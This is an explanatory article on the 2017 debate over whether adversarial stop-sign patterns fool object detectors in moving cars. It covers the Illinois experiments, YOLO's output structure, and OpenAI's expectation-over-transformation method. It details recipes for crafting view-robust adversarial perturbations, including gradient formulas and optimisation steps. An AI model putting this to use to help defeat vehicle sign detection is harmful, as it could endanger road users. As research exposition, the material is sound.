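# The 2017 dispute over whether sign detectors in moving cars resist adversarial examples

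## What was known about adversarial images before July 2017

In July 2017 Lu, Sibai and two colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that stop signs altered to fool image-recognition software pose little danger to self-driving cars, because a moving camera films a sign from many distances and angles and the software recognises it in most of the frames. Within a week OpenAI responded with images that kept their effect across a range of scales and angles. Other groups followed within months, and by December three of the four Illinois researchers had themselves printed a sign that the software often missed. The dispute mattered because a car that misses a stop sign can kill someone. It also mattered for the standing of research on adversarial images, because the Illinois group had written that if nobody could build a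 pattern that worked from most viewpoints, such patterns might prove "a curiosity with little practical impact".

### How a small change misleads a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. The alteration is called a perturbation. A model receives a colour image as three numbers per pixel, each from 0 to 255, so a perturbation is often measured by the largest change to any of these numbers, written ε. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept ε between 2 and 16 in their tests with photographs, because people see changes of that size as faint noise, if they notice them at all.

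The simplest recipe they used, the fast method, needs a single step. A model comes with a cost function J, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker works out for every number in the image whether raising it would push J up or down, then moves all of them by ε in whichever direction pushes J up:

X_adv = X + ε · sign(∇J(X, y))

Here X is the original image, y is its correct label and ∇J is the gradient, the list of those ups and downs. Each change has little effect alone, but an image at the input size of AlexNet, a standard recognition network of the time, holds more than 150,000 numbers, and that many small changes can alter the output greatly when they all push it the same way. Random noise isn't coordinated like this, and it causes far fewer errors even when it is much stronger. Iterative methods repeat the step many times, changing each number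 by 1 at a time, which gives finer perturbations. One variant steers the model towards the label that had the lowest probability at the start.

Computing the gradient requires full access to the model's structure and weights, and an attack that uses such access is called a white-box attack. An attacker without it can build the perturbation on another model and rely on transfer, the tendency of perturbations made on one model to work against others. Kurakin and colleagues showed a phone app several printed images made for a different network, and the app mislabelled them. However, transfer was inconsistent on realistic photographs. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, tested three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When the perturbations were barely visible, a network's top five guesses included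 the right label for only 10 to 20% of images if the perturbations were made on that network, but for at least 40 to 60% if they were made on another.

### One label or many boxes

Most of this work attacked classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, but a car needs a detector. Suppose a frame from a car's camera shows a street, two parked cars and a stop sign near the right edge. A classifier receives the frame shrunk to perhaps 224 by 224 pixels and returns a probability for every label it knows, and the highest may well be for "car". A person or another program has to crop out the sign before the classifier can give a useful answer about it. The attacker then has to make any one wrong label more probable than "stop sign" in an image that the sign nearly fills.

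A detector takes the full scene and gives each object a bounding box, a label and a score. YOLO, the detector that the Illinois group tested, does this in one pass. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) describes how it resizes the frame to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a 7 by 7 grid of cells. Each cell predicts two boxes, 98 in all, and each box has a confidence, which estimates both whether the box holds an object and how well it fits. The cell also gives a probability for each label, which is multiplied by the box's confidence to get the score.

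Suppose the cell under the centre of the stop sign gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9 and its better box a confidence of 0.8. The box's score is the product, 0.72. A neighbouring cell proposes an overlapping stop-sign box with a score of 0.45. A score threshold such as 0.3 removes the dozens of weak boxes on road and sky but leaves both of these. Non-maximal suppression then keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the ones that overlap it heavily. This leaves one box around the sign and one around each car.

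*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) splits detection into two stages. Earlier layers first extract a feature map, a coarse grid of patterns, from the frame. A small network then slides over this map and, at each of roughly 2,400 positions, scores nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes for whether they contain any object. Around 300 of the resulting proposals go on to a second network, which labels each one and adjusts its box. Faster R-CNN ran at about 5 frames a second on a graphics processor, compared with 45 for the basic YOLO.

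To hide the sign from either detector, an attacker has to lower the score of every box on it below the threshold, including boxes that frame it a little too high or too wide. The attacker does not control how the boxes crop the sign, and inaccurate boxes became part of the dispute later in 2017.

### Printed pages and printed glasses

In earlier attacks on neural networks, researchers fed the altered image file directly to the model. Kurakin and colleagues also altered images to fool a model, the ImageNet classifier Inception v3, but they printed the clean and altered versions on office paper, photographed the pages with a Nexus 5x phone and ran the classifier on the photographs. Each setting used 102 randomly chosen images. The team also reported a destruction rate, which covers the images that the classifier got right when clean and wrong when altered. It is the share of those images whose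 altered version the classifier got right once it was printed and photographed.

| Method and ε | Clean photo labelled correctly | Altered file labelled correctly | Altered photo labelled correctly | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 16 | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Fast, 4 | 72.5% | 33.3% | 52.9% | 46.7% |
| Basic iterative, 16 | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Basic iterative, 4 | 63.7% | 12.7% | 48.0% | 52.4% |
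| Least likely label, 16 | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
| Least likely label, 4 | 76.8% | 9.8% | 75.8% | 90.3% |

The crude fast method survived printing and photographing best. The least-likely-label method, which fooled the classifier on nearly every file at ε = 16, lost most of its effect on paper. In general, success on screen was a poor guide to success on paper. When the team kept only images whose altered files fooled the classifier with a confidence of at least 80%, the destruction rate of the basic iterative method at ε = 16 rose from 40% to 60%. The team attributed this to iterative methods' reliance on subtle combinations of pixel values, which printing and photographing disturb. In separate digital tests, changing brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative perturbations, while blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80 to 90% of the iterative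 ones. Blur matters most for a road sign, because distance affects a fine pattern in much the same way.

Distance and angle hardly varied in this experiment. The photographers did not control either carefully, but they pointed the phone roughly straight at the page, in normal indoor light. Software then located QR codes in the corners of the page, straightened the photograph and cut out each picture at its original size. The classifier therefore received the perturbation at its intended scale, wherever the phone had been.

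Printed perturbations may survive less reliably than the 2016 percentages in the table suggest, although the evidence for this comes from only six images. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports a repeat of the test with those images, an iPhone 13 Pro and the same range of ε. Printing destroyed ordinary fast and iterative perturbations, and the classifier labelled the photographs correctly. Attacks that took into account the model's output on real photographs did work.

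In *Accessorize to a Crime*, an October 2016 conference paper, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues attacked face recognition and expected that subtle changes would not survive printing. Their digital attacks on whole faces altered a pixel by 1.7 on average, whereas printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9. So they gave up on invisibility, confined the perturbation to the front of a pair of eyeglass frames (about 6.5% of the face image) and allowed large colour changes there. They optimised a single pattern over a set of photographs of the wearer, penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and colours that the printer could not reproduce. At each step they also randomly shifted the frames by up to three pixels and turned them by up to four degrees, so that the pattern would still work if the glasses sat slightly askew.

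Three of the researchers then wore the printed glasses in front of a camera, and two networks trained to recognize their faces classified the images. The networks failed to identify the wearer in 80 to 100% of images, though the attack worked for one man on one of the networks only with larger frames. Impersonating a specific person was harder. Four of six attempts succeeded in about 88% of images or more, and the other two in about 16%.

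Viewpoint was again nearly constant. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows, and changed their pose slightly. Lu and colleagues later described both experiments as single photos taken from a short distance. This is not quite fair to Sharif and colleagues, who took 30 to 50 images in each session, but it is right about the distance. Sharif's team also listed uncontrolled distance and street lighting as problems for future work.

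### What framing and distance do to a pattern

There was already some evidence that viewpoint would matter. Luo and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation that pushed the correct label out of a network's top five guesses, then cropped the image to the object and ran the network again. AlexNet had the right label in its top five for 78% of clean images, 0.5% of perturbed ones and 78% of perturbed ones after cropping. The other two networks recovered to 83%. When the team instead built the perturbation for the cropped object and then shifted the crop so that about 12% of it was background, accuracy rose from 2 or 3% to between 77 and 83%, so removing the background does not explain the recovery. They hypothesized that training on objects at many positions and sizes makes a network tolerant of such changes in the object, but that this tolerance does not extend to the perturbation.

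It is less clear how far that applies to a determined attacker. These were the smallest perturbations that worked at all, so weakening them slightly was enough to undo them. Perturbations five to eight times larger fooled the networks even after the crop. An attacker who knew the crop could also build a perturbation for it, although a different crop then weakened that one. Each perturbation was specific to one framing, whereas Sharif and colleagues had optimised theirs over many photographs.

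A car that approaches a sign changes the framing continuously, and simple geometry gives the amount. For a sign that faces the camera,

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × sign width ÷ distance

A camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view has a focal length of 960 ÷ tan 30°, or about 1,663 pixels. The largest US stop-sign size that Lu and colleagues list is 30 inches (0.762 m). Detectors usually shrink the frame before processing it, and the table below is for frames reduced to 608 pixels wide.

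| Distance | Sign width in the camera frame | Sign width after resizing | Width of sign surface per resized pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 253 pixels | 80 pixels | 0.9 cm |
| 10 m | 127 pixels | 40 pixels | 1.9 cm |
| 20 m | 63 pixels | 20 pixels | 3.8 cm |
| 50 m | 25 pixels | 8 pixels | 9.5 cm |

At 10 m, a detail 1 cm wide covers about half a pixel of the resized frame. The camera and the resizing step average it with its surroundings, so black and white stripes of that width look nearly grey. A patch 10 cm wide covers about five pixels at 10 m and one at 50 m. Fine patterns therefore disappear at shorter distances than coarse ones.

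The table understates the problem for the fine pattern. A 1 cm detail fills a whole pixel only once the car is within about 5.3 m, and a sign 3 m to the side of the camera's path leaves a 60-degree view at about 5.2 m, so the pattern would work over almost no distance. This depends heavily on resolution. If a detector kept all 1,920 pixels, the same detail would fill a whole pixel from about 17 m.

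A detector's output at long range is weak evidence of whether an attack works, because the detector can easily miss an unaltered sign that looks so small. Redmon and colleagues acknowledged that YOLO has trouble placing small objects precisely, and in their 448-pixel version a sign 50 m away would be about 6 pixels wide, in a grid cell 64 pixels wide. A pattern coarse enough to stay visible grows fivefold in the image as the car moves from 50 m to 10 m away. The results of Luo and colleagues gave some reason to expect that the pattern would lose its effect at most of those sizes unless the attacker had designed it for all of them.

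## July 2017: the Illinois experiments on stop signs seen from a car

Jiajun Lu, Hussein Sibai, Evan Fabry and David Forsyth tested a similar expectation. They altered pictures of stop signs, printed them, photographed the prints at two distances and then drove towards some of the prints with the YOLO detector running in the car.

### From misread frames to a safe car

The argument rests on the claim that an altered sign fools a detector only within a narrow range of distances and angles. An approaching car soon leaves that range, so the detector finds the sign in most frames. A simple program can then compare frames and correct the mistakes.

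The group had in mind a program that takes a majority vote over the most recent frames. It reports a stop sign when the detector finds one in more than half of them, and each new frame replaces the oldest. With a window of five frames, for instance, the detector could misread two and the program would still report the sign.

The group also argued that attacks are weaker at a distance, so the vote should begin with many correct frames once the sign is within the detector's range, before the car is close enough for the pattern to work. This matters because a car has to start braking well before it reaches the sign. The vote remained a proposal, and later researchers studied whether it would protect a car by looking at what the car does.

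The group left open whether someone could "construct examples that are adversarial for many or most viewing conditions". They thought such examples would reveal a lot about how deep networks represent patterns internally. Their conclusion is narrower than their title. It covers existing methods applied to stop signs, with their own images and controlled tests, and they claimed only that people "might not need to worry" in many real circumstances.

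### Three attacks with a very large limit

The group altered its images in three ways, two of which were the fast and iterative methods that Kurakin and colleagues had used. It set ε, the most any pixel value could change, at 51 out of 255. That is more than three times the largest ε in the photographs of 2016, and large enough for the changes to be clearly visible.

L-BFGS, the remaining method, is a general-purpose optimiser. The attacker uses it to search for the image that minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that grows with the difference between the model's output and the output the attacker wants. L-BFGS stores the last few gradients and uses them to estimate how the slope is changing, so it can take longer and better-aimed steps than a method that uses only the sign of the current gradient. The balance between the two terms limits the change, so the attacker doesn't have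 to fix an ε in advance.

The group chose the large limit to give the attacker an advantage. They had also tried small limits, and those attacks had even less effect when printed. They accepted that the large limit made their results hard to compare with earlier work, but preferred it because it made their point clearer.

### An attack on everything YOLO outputs

Researchers had designed these recipes for classifiers. To use them on YOLO, the group treated the detector's whole output as one flat vector of box coordinates, box confidences and label probabilities. They picked a target vector with the same near-zero value in every place and changed the image so that YOLO's output moved towards it. For the one-step method this gives

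X_adv = X − ε · sign(∇D(f(X), t))

Here f(X) is YOLO's output for the image, t is the target and D measures the distance between them. The formula has a minus sign, unlike the one for classifiers, because the attacker now wants to make this distance smaller. If the output fell to nearly zero everywhere, no box would have enough confidence to pass the threshold, and YOLO would detect neither the sign nor anything else in the picture.

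This is an inefficient way to hide one sign. With a 7 by 7 grid, two boxes per cell and the 80 labels of COCO, a large photograph collection that includes stop signs, each cell outputs 8 box coordinates, 2 confidences and 80 label probabilities. The vector therefore holds 4,410 numbers. Only 49 of these are stop-sign probabilities, and a single sign depends on the few cells near it. Numbers already close to zero add little to the distance, but the 392 box coordinates often aren't close to zero, and shrinking a box over empty road does nothing to hide a sign beside it.

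In their discussion, the group called the method "not an ideal method of attack", because much of its optimization goes toward unrelated goals, and accepted that this may have made their signs easier to detect. They proposed to single out the stop-sign confidence in future work. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) made that change in December in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, with a loss that averages the stop-sign score over many video frames. The July results therefore come from a weak attack with a large ε, which can't fully make up for a loss that doesn't focus on the stop-sign score.

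The group also built patterns against a classifier and relied on transfer to make them work on YOLO.

### Paper signs at half a metre and a metre and a half

For the first physical test, the group printed clean and altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. They used 100 images for the attacks on YOLO and 30 for the attacks on the classifier, and ran YOLO on all the photographs. Because a detector also makes some mistakes on clean signs, they recommended taking several photographs in the same setting. In their experience, ordinary errors occurred at random, while the effect of a perturbation was consistent.

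| Attack | Images | Distance | Clean prints detected | Altered prints detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, on YOLO | 100 | 0.5 m | 65% | 29% |
| Iterative, on YOLO | 100 | 1.5 m | 28% | 27% |
| One attack on the classifier | 30 | 1.5 m | 30% | 7% |

Quartz, a news site, asked other specialists about the paper within days. Ian Goodfellow, a Google researcher who had worked on the 2016 photographs with Kurakin, replied that "the adversarial examples do clearly interfere" with the stop-sign detector. The results at 0.5 m support him and show that a printed pattern can disturb a detector. After printing and photography, the iterative pattern still removed more than half of the detections, even though its loss function wasted some of the optimization on the rest of the scene.

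At 1.5 m, the detector missed 72 of the 100 clean prints, which left only 28 signs that a pattern could hide. That weakens the figures for this distance, which otherwise look much better for the Illinois group. In one of the group's examples, YOLO found the clean sign and every altered version at 0.5 m, but none of them at 1.5 m.

That doesn't explain the whole result. If the iterative pattern had kept its strength, it would have removed the same share of detections at both distances, and YOLO would have found about 12 of the altered signs at 1.5 m instead of 27. The 28 clean signs that YOLO could still find were probably the clearest and so the hardest to hide, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, this pattern seems to have lost most of its effect when the camera moved back by a metre, as the group had predicted.

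One pattern from the classifier attacks, however, worked better at 1.5 m than at 0.5 m. At 1.5 m, YOLO detected 7% of the signs carrying it, against 30% of the clean prints. With 30 images, that is two signs against nine, too few to measure the strength of the effect. The group's explanation was that perturbations from the classifier were generally coarser and so remained visible from further away. This fits the geometry of pixels and patches, but it complicates the claim that attacks weaken with distance. A coarse pattern can become more effective as the camera moves away, at least up to a point, and an attacker can choose to use one.

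### Working out a destruction rate

The group summarised the print tests with the destruction rate, the measure from the 2016 photographs. Write C = 1 when the model gets an image right and C = 0 when it doesn't, and let T stand for printing and photographing. For a set of images X with altered versions X_adv, the rate in Kurakin and colleagues is

d = Σ C(X) · (1 − C(X_adv)) · C(T(X_adv)) ÷ Σ C(X) · (1 − C(X_adv))

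The bottom line counts the images whose alteration worked on file, and the top line counts those among them whose alteration failed on paper.

With the iterative attack, YOLO found 29 of the 100 altered signs after printing at 0.5 m and 27 at 1.5 m. If we assume for simplicity that it had found the sign in all 100 clean files and in none of the 100 altered ones, d would be 29% and 27%. By this measure the attack survived very well at both distances, but the measure also counts as successes the signs that YOLO missed only because they looked small.

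A fairer count includes only the signs whose clean print YOLO could find at the same distance. If all the altered signs it found are in that set, the destruction rate is 45% (29 of 65) at 0.5 m and 96% (27 of 28) at 1.5 m. The group reported destruction rates that were high in most cases and rose with distance, which matches the fairer count but not the plain one. However, the 1.5 m rate is based on only 28 signs.

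### What the two distances mean on a road

An A4 page is 21 cm wide. The standard US stop sign is 30 inches (76 cm) wide on single-lane roads and 36 inches (91 cm) on multi-lane ones, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *2009 Edition Chapter 2B. Regulatory Signs, Barricades, and Gates* (2009). If the printed sign filled the width of the page, a 30-inch sign would look the same size to the same camera from 3.6 times as far away. The test distances of 0.5 m and 1.5 m would then correspond to about 1.8 m and 5.4 m on the road for a 30-inch sign, and about 2.2 m and 6.5 m for a 36-inch sign.

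By then a car at normal speed can no longer stop at the sign. The typical stopping distance at 30 mph is 23 m, made up of 9 m while the driver reacts and 14 m of braking, according to Cornwall Council's *Speeding*, a British road-safety page. A computer might react faster, but the car would still need 14 m to brake. To reproduce the view from 14 to 23 m, the group would have needed to photograph the A4 prints from roughly 3.9 to 6.3 m. If the printed sign filled only half the width of the page, the road distances would double to 3.6 m and 10.9 m, still too close to stop in time.

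YOLO would probably have found hardly any paper signs from 4 m or more, whether clean or altered, partly due to the choice of detector and the resolution. In October the four authors ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on another group's videos of stop signs. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, reported that YOLO failed significantly earlier as a sign shrank in the picture. With full-resolution video, Faster R-CNN accurately found even small, distant signs. Using a detector like Faster R-CNN in July could have shown whether the patterns had any effect at the distances where a car has to decide.

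A majority vote also needs the detector to find a sign in more than half of the frames, but under the iterative attack YOLO found the altered signs in only 29% and 27% of cases. These are shares of 100 different signs, so they don't measure how often YOLO would find any one sign in successive frames. If each frame were an independent draw at the 0.5 m rates, a majority of five frames would report a clean sign 76% of the time and an altered one 15% of the time. Voting would widen the gap between clean and altered signs because it strengthens whichever answer the detector gives more often. At 1.5 m, it would miss most of the clean signs too.

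Real frames are not independent, and the group's own observation about errors suggests how they are related. If ordinary mistakes are random and adversarial effects are consistent, a vote removes ordinary mistakes better than adversarial ones. The case for voting therefore depends on the car leaving the pattern's effective range of views soon enough.

### The drive towards the sign

The road test was closer to the situation the group cared about. The researchers printed two stop signs and versions of them altered by the attacks on the detector, eight images in all, on two 34-by-44-inch posters. They printed one more image and its altered versions on two further posters. They cut out the signs and fixed them, one at a time, to a real stop sign. They mounted a Logitech C922 Pro webcam on the windscreen of a Lincoln MKZ and connected it to a server in the car, which ran YOLO through a program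 called darkflow. Then they drove towards the sign several times while the system recorded and processed two frames a second.

YOLO rarely mislabelled the altered signs. In one run it labelled an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and as a stop sign in all the others. In the remaining runs the altered and clean prints gave similar results. YOLO first detected all the prints, clean and altered, at a shorter distance than it did a real stop sign. The group attributed this to the prints' smaller size, blurrier image and duller surface. The clean prints are the most useful part of the design, because without them a reader might have blamed the late detection on the perturbation.

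The small prints make the test harder to apply to real signs. If four images of equal size shared a poster, each was at most 17 by 22 inches. A 17-inch-wide sign at 10 m takes up as much of the picture as a 30-inch sign at about 18 m. If an attacker covered a full-size sign, the pattern would appear nearly twice as wide at the same distance.

The group offered two explanations for the weak effect. One was the argument about changing distance and angle, and the other was that the camera never came close enough to pick up the perturbation before the sign left the picture. If the pattern was too fine for the camera throughout the approach, the car may never have entered the pattern's working range. The drive would then show only that a webcam can't resolve a fine pattern on a small print, not that a car moves out of that range. A sharper camera or a coarser pattern could change the outcome on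 the same route.

The number of frames is another limit. At 30 mph a car covers 13.4 m a second, so a camera that takes two frames a second records one every 6.7 m. Over the last 30 m it records four or five frames, at about 30, 23, 17, 10 and 3 m, and a roadside sign may be out of view by the last one. If the driver braked evenly to a halt over the same 30 m, the car would take about four and a half seconds to stop and the camera would record about nine frames.

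The group's description leaves out the car's speed, so it is hard to judge how much the two sports-ball frames matter. They would be a minor problem among nine frames, but they would be close to half of four or five, and a vote over a short window might have given the wrong result. The group thought the likely cause was low resolution and ordinary detection error rather than the perturbation. That may be right, and the rule of thumb about random and consistent errors offered a way to check. If YOLO had called the same print a sports ball at the same distance on repeated drives, the perturbation would have been the better explanation.

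The sparse frames could also have missed a pattern that worked only between 12 and 15 m. An effect that brief would hardly matter to a car that takes a majority vote across frames, so the sparse frames are a smaller problem for the group's conclusion than the fineness of the patterns. But with so few frames, the drive could not measure the range of distances over which a pattern worked. A camera at 30 frames a second would have recorded about 67 frames over the same 30 m.

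### One angle and a toilet

The evidence on angle came from a lab test of a poster printed with a clean stop sign and a version altered with the fast method. YOLO labelled both signs correctly from 20 cm to 2 m, except that at around 20 cm one camera angle consistently led it to label the altered sign as a toilet, while it still recognised the clean one. In the group's published video sequence, the mistake lasts for two frames and disappears at every other angle.

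The consistency of the error and the clean sign beside it make this a fairly convincing adversarial effect, and it did depend on the angle. But the experiment used a single sign at a very short distance. If the print was at least as wide as an A4 page, 20 cm is equivalent to less than a metre from a 30-inch sign, which is too close for any car's camera to be viewing it. The group called the experiment simple and wanted to design a comprehensive one. They considered the effect of distance verified by many experiments, but the effect of angle a hypothesis.

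On a straight road, angle probably matters less than their argument implies. If the sign stands 3 m to the side of the camera's path and faces along the road, the camera views it about 6 degrees off straight on at 30 m and about 17 degrees off at 10 m. Over those 20 m the sign triples in apparent size, but the slant makes it look only about 4% narrower. The angle changes quickly only in the last few metres, after the car should have braked. A pattern that kept working despite a threefold change in scale and a modest change in angle would work for most of the useful part of the approach.

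### Patterns made for a single view

All three attack methods calculated their patterns from an unaltered image file. They did not include smaller, tilted or blurred copies of the sign, so they did not favour patterns that would survive such changes. The patterns often failed when viewed from other positions, which is useful evidence about attacks of this kind. It is much weaker evidence about an attacker who prepares for a car's approach, and the threat to self-driving cars comes from that attacker.

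It was already partly known how to design a pattern that works across different views. Sharif and colleagues had built small random movements into the design of their eyeglass pattern, and the Illinois group cited that work. The group could have answered that a few pixels of movement indoors are much less than the change in view during an approach over tens of metres, and that a pattern for so many views at once might not exist. In July 2017 nobody had shown one on a detector. It was therefore reasonable to leave open whether a pattern could work under most viewing conditions, though doing so conflicts with the reassurance in the paper's title that there is no need to worry.

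Forsyth put the claim more modestly to Quartz, saying that the work examined a small question, whether traditional, straightforward adversarial examples would work on self-driving cars, and that "the correct conclusion is 'more research is needed.'" By October, Lu and colleagues were saying that they had "speculated" about the effect of scale and orientation, and were describing the July result as a failure to produce a sign that fooled a detector. The experiments support this modest version well, but they support the stronger claim, that a moving camera is itself a defence, only for fine patterns from a badly aimed attack.

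Nicolas Papernot, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University and a frequent co-author of Goodfellow's, agreed with his criticism and told Quartz he would expect a more sophisticated attacker to craft a pattern that works from different angles. At OpenAI, Anish Athalye first repeated the Illinois result, "in a sense", as he put it, and then tried to break it. On 17 July he published *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017), which included pictures of a kitten that fooled a classifier across a range of sizes and angles.

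## July 2017: images that stay adversarial across scales and angles

Athalye agreed with the Illinois group about ordinary attacks. He altered a photograph of a tabby cat so that Inception v3, the classifier that Kurakin and colleagues had attacked, labelled it a desktop computer. When he enlarged the altered picture by a factor of just 1.002, "tabby cat" became the more probable label again.

Inception v3 takes pictures 299 pixels wide. Enlarging one by 0.2% moves its outermost pixels by about 0.3 of a pixel and the rest by less. The software blends neighbouring pixels slightly to do this, and that was enough to stop the adversarial pattern from working. The image of a road sign 10 m away grows by the same proportion when the camera moves 2 cm closer.

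The printed perturbations of 2016 had held up better, and many still worked after being printed and photographed with a phone. One reason may be that Athalye was aiming for a specific wrong label, whereas the fast method, the most robust in the 2016 tests, only pushed the classifier away from the right one. One picture isn't enough to tell how typical the figure of 1.002 is, but it agrees with the Illinois results.

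According to Quartz, Athalye and his colleagues produced their reply in five days. It was a pattern designed for many views at once, the kind Papernot had expected.

### Averaging over views

On 24 July Athalye and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, set out the method in a paper. In October Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) named it expectation over transformation in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, a much enlarged version of the paper.

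An ordinary attack that aims at a chosen wrong label y_t starts from a picture x and looks for an altered picture x′ that solves

maximise log P(y_t | x′), with every pixel value of x′ within ε of its value in x

P(y_t | x′) is the probability that the classifier gives the wrong label. The formula covers one picture in one position, so the search does not select for patterns that still work after the picture is enlarged.

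To include changes of view, the attacker chooses a range of transformations and how likely each one is. This distribution is written T. A single transformation t might enlarge the picture 2.3 times, or turn it by 10 degrees. The attacker then solves

maximise E[log P(y_t | t(x′))] for t drawn from T, with the same limit on x′

where E stands for the average over all the transformations. There is still only one altered picture, x′, but the classifier now receives the transformed version t(x′).

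Averaging the logarithm of the probability, rather than the probability itself, can change which pattern the search ranks higher. Suppose an uneven pattern gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 in eight views out of ten and 0.001 in the other two, while an even pattern gives it 0.6 in all ten. The uneven pattern has the higher average probability, 0.79 against 0.60. But its average logarithm is lower, −1.39 against −0.51, because the logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero. The search therefore ranks the even pattern higher. That pattern makes the wrong label the most probable in every view, which is what an attacker wants when the camera keeps moving.

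Nobody can compute the average exactly, since there are infinitely many zooms and angles. The search only needs its gradient, however, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. With two equally likely views, a small change to a pixel changes the average by half of its effect on one view plus half of its effect on the other. The same rule holds for a continuous range of views, provided that the probabilities of the views don't depend on the picture. Here they don't, because the attacker fixed T in advance. This gives

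∇E[log P(y_t | t(x′))] = E[∇log P(y_t | t(x′))] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇log P(y_t | tᵢ(x′))

for n transformations t₁ to tₙ drawn at random. A small sample gives a noisy estimate, but the estimate is right on average, and the attacker draws a new sample at every step, so the errors tend to cancel over hundreds of steps.

Averaging also changes which pixels the attack relies on. Suppose brightening one pixel helps the attack a lot at the original size but harms it almost as much after a 10% enlargement, while brightening a second pixel helps a little at both sizes. An attack on the original size alone would mostly use the first pixel. When the attack averages over both sizes, the first pixel's effects nearly cancel, so it relies more on the second. The effects of fine detail are more likely to cancel, because a slight change of scale moves it onto different pixels.

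The attacker must also be able to trace the gradient back through each transformation. This is easy for an enlargement because each pixel of the enlarged picture is a weighted sum of a few original pixels, and the gradient passes back to them with the same weights.

### One step of the search

Athalye, in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, published working code for a picture of a cat that Inception v3 labels as guacamole even when it is rotated. At each step, the program picks ten random angles of up to 45 degrees in either direction, rotates a copy of the current picture by each angle, and runs the classifier on each copy. The loss for a copy is minus the logarithm of the probability of "guacamole". The program averages the ten losses, computes the gradient of this average with respect to the pixels of the unrotated picture, and moves the pixels slightly in the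 direction that lowers the loss. It then resets any pixel value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original photograph, or left the valid range, to the nearest allowed value.

The program repeats this 300 times. At the last step the average loss was 0.0023, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.8% for "guacamole".

Athalye's ordinary version of the same attack failed when he turned the picture by 22.5 degrees. It used a limit of 2/255 and 100 steps, with one run of the classifier per step. The robust version needed about 30 times as many runs, which still takes little computation. Its limit was also four times as large, so comparing the two guacamole cats can't separate the effect of averaging from the effect of the larger change.

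### A cat from 1x to 5x

Athalye and Sutskever's July paper contains a better comparison, in which all attacks had the same limit. They again used Inception v3 and a picture of a tabby cat, this time with "oil filter" as the wrong label. They allowed each pixel value to change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, a quarter of what the Illinois group had allowed, and changed only pixels inside a box around the cat. Then they tested the altered pictures at zooms from 1x to 5x.

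The ordinary attack worked only at 1x scale. An attack optimised for five fixed scales worked at those scales but failed between them. When Athalye and Sutskever drew scales at random from the whole range during optimisation, the picture kept its wrong label throughout that range.

The failure between the five scales shows why random sampling matters. With only five scales to satisfy, the search could find details that worked at those scales and no others. A car passes through every distance on its way to a sign, so such a pattern would work only for a few brief moments. Drawing new scales at every step prevents this, because the search has no fixed set of scales to fit.

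A fivefold zoom matches the change in a sign's apparent size as a car drives from 50 m to 10 m away, so the range was wide enough to be relevant to driving. But in a camera frame reduced to 608 pixels across, a stop sign 50 m away is only about 8 pixels wide, which leaves far fewer pixels for an adversarial pattern than a picture that fills a classifier's input.

The OpenAI post also included a cat picture made to stay adversarial under more kinds of change. During the search, Athalye varied the scale and added random rotations, shifts in position, noise and changes in overall brightness. He then tested the picture on new random transformations, and it stayed adversarial. This matters because a picture tested only on the transformations used to make it could still fail on others, as the five-scale one did.

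The evidence from real cameras was limited in July. Athalye and Sutskever checked their method with a phone camera but reported no success rate. Quartz described a printed picture of a kitten that the software classified as a monitor or a desktop computer from several angles and distances. This shows that the effect could survive printing and an uncontrolled viewpoint, but not how often it did.

### A thousand pictures, a turtle and a baseball

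Later versions of the paper added the missing numbers. Athalye and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, chose a random wrong label for each, and made one altered version of each photograph. They tested every altered version under 1,000 random combinations of scale, rotation, position, brightness and noise. On average, Inception v3 gave the chosen wrong label in 96.4% of views and the right label in 0.9%. For the unaltered photographs, it gave the right label in 70% of views.

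Even the least successful of the thousand pictures worked in about 80% of views. The Illinois group had proposed taking a majority vote across frames. If each frame had an independent 80% chance of getting the wrong label, that label would win a five-frame vote 94% of the time.

The range of scales was much narrower than in July, though, running from 0.9 to 1.4. That is a ratio of about 1.6, equivalent to driving from 16 m to 10 m away from a sign. The images were also rotated by up to 22.5 degrees either way within the plane of the picture, as if someone had tilted the camera sideways. A car's camera rarely tilts like that, and the changes did not include the slant it sees as the car passes a sign. The 96.4% result is strong evidence that the method works reliably on ordinary photographs, but it is weaker evidence about a long approach than the test of a single cat image at 1x to 5x.

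The team also extended the method to solid objects. The attacker now controls an object's texture, meaning the colours on its surface, and the transformation t is the process that turns this texture into a picture of the object in a certain pose. This process can be differentiated because, for any fixed pose and lighting, each pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. The attacker can get the weights from a standard graphics program and recomputes them for every new pose.

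With a texture, a limit on each pixel makes less sense, because what matters is how the object looks. The team therefore replaced the limit with a penalty inside the average:

maximise E[log P(y_t | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖]

LAB codes colours so that equal distances correspond to roughly equal differences as people see them. The penalty measures how different the altered object looks from the original in the same view, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

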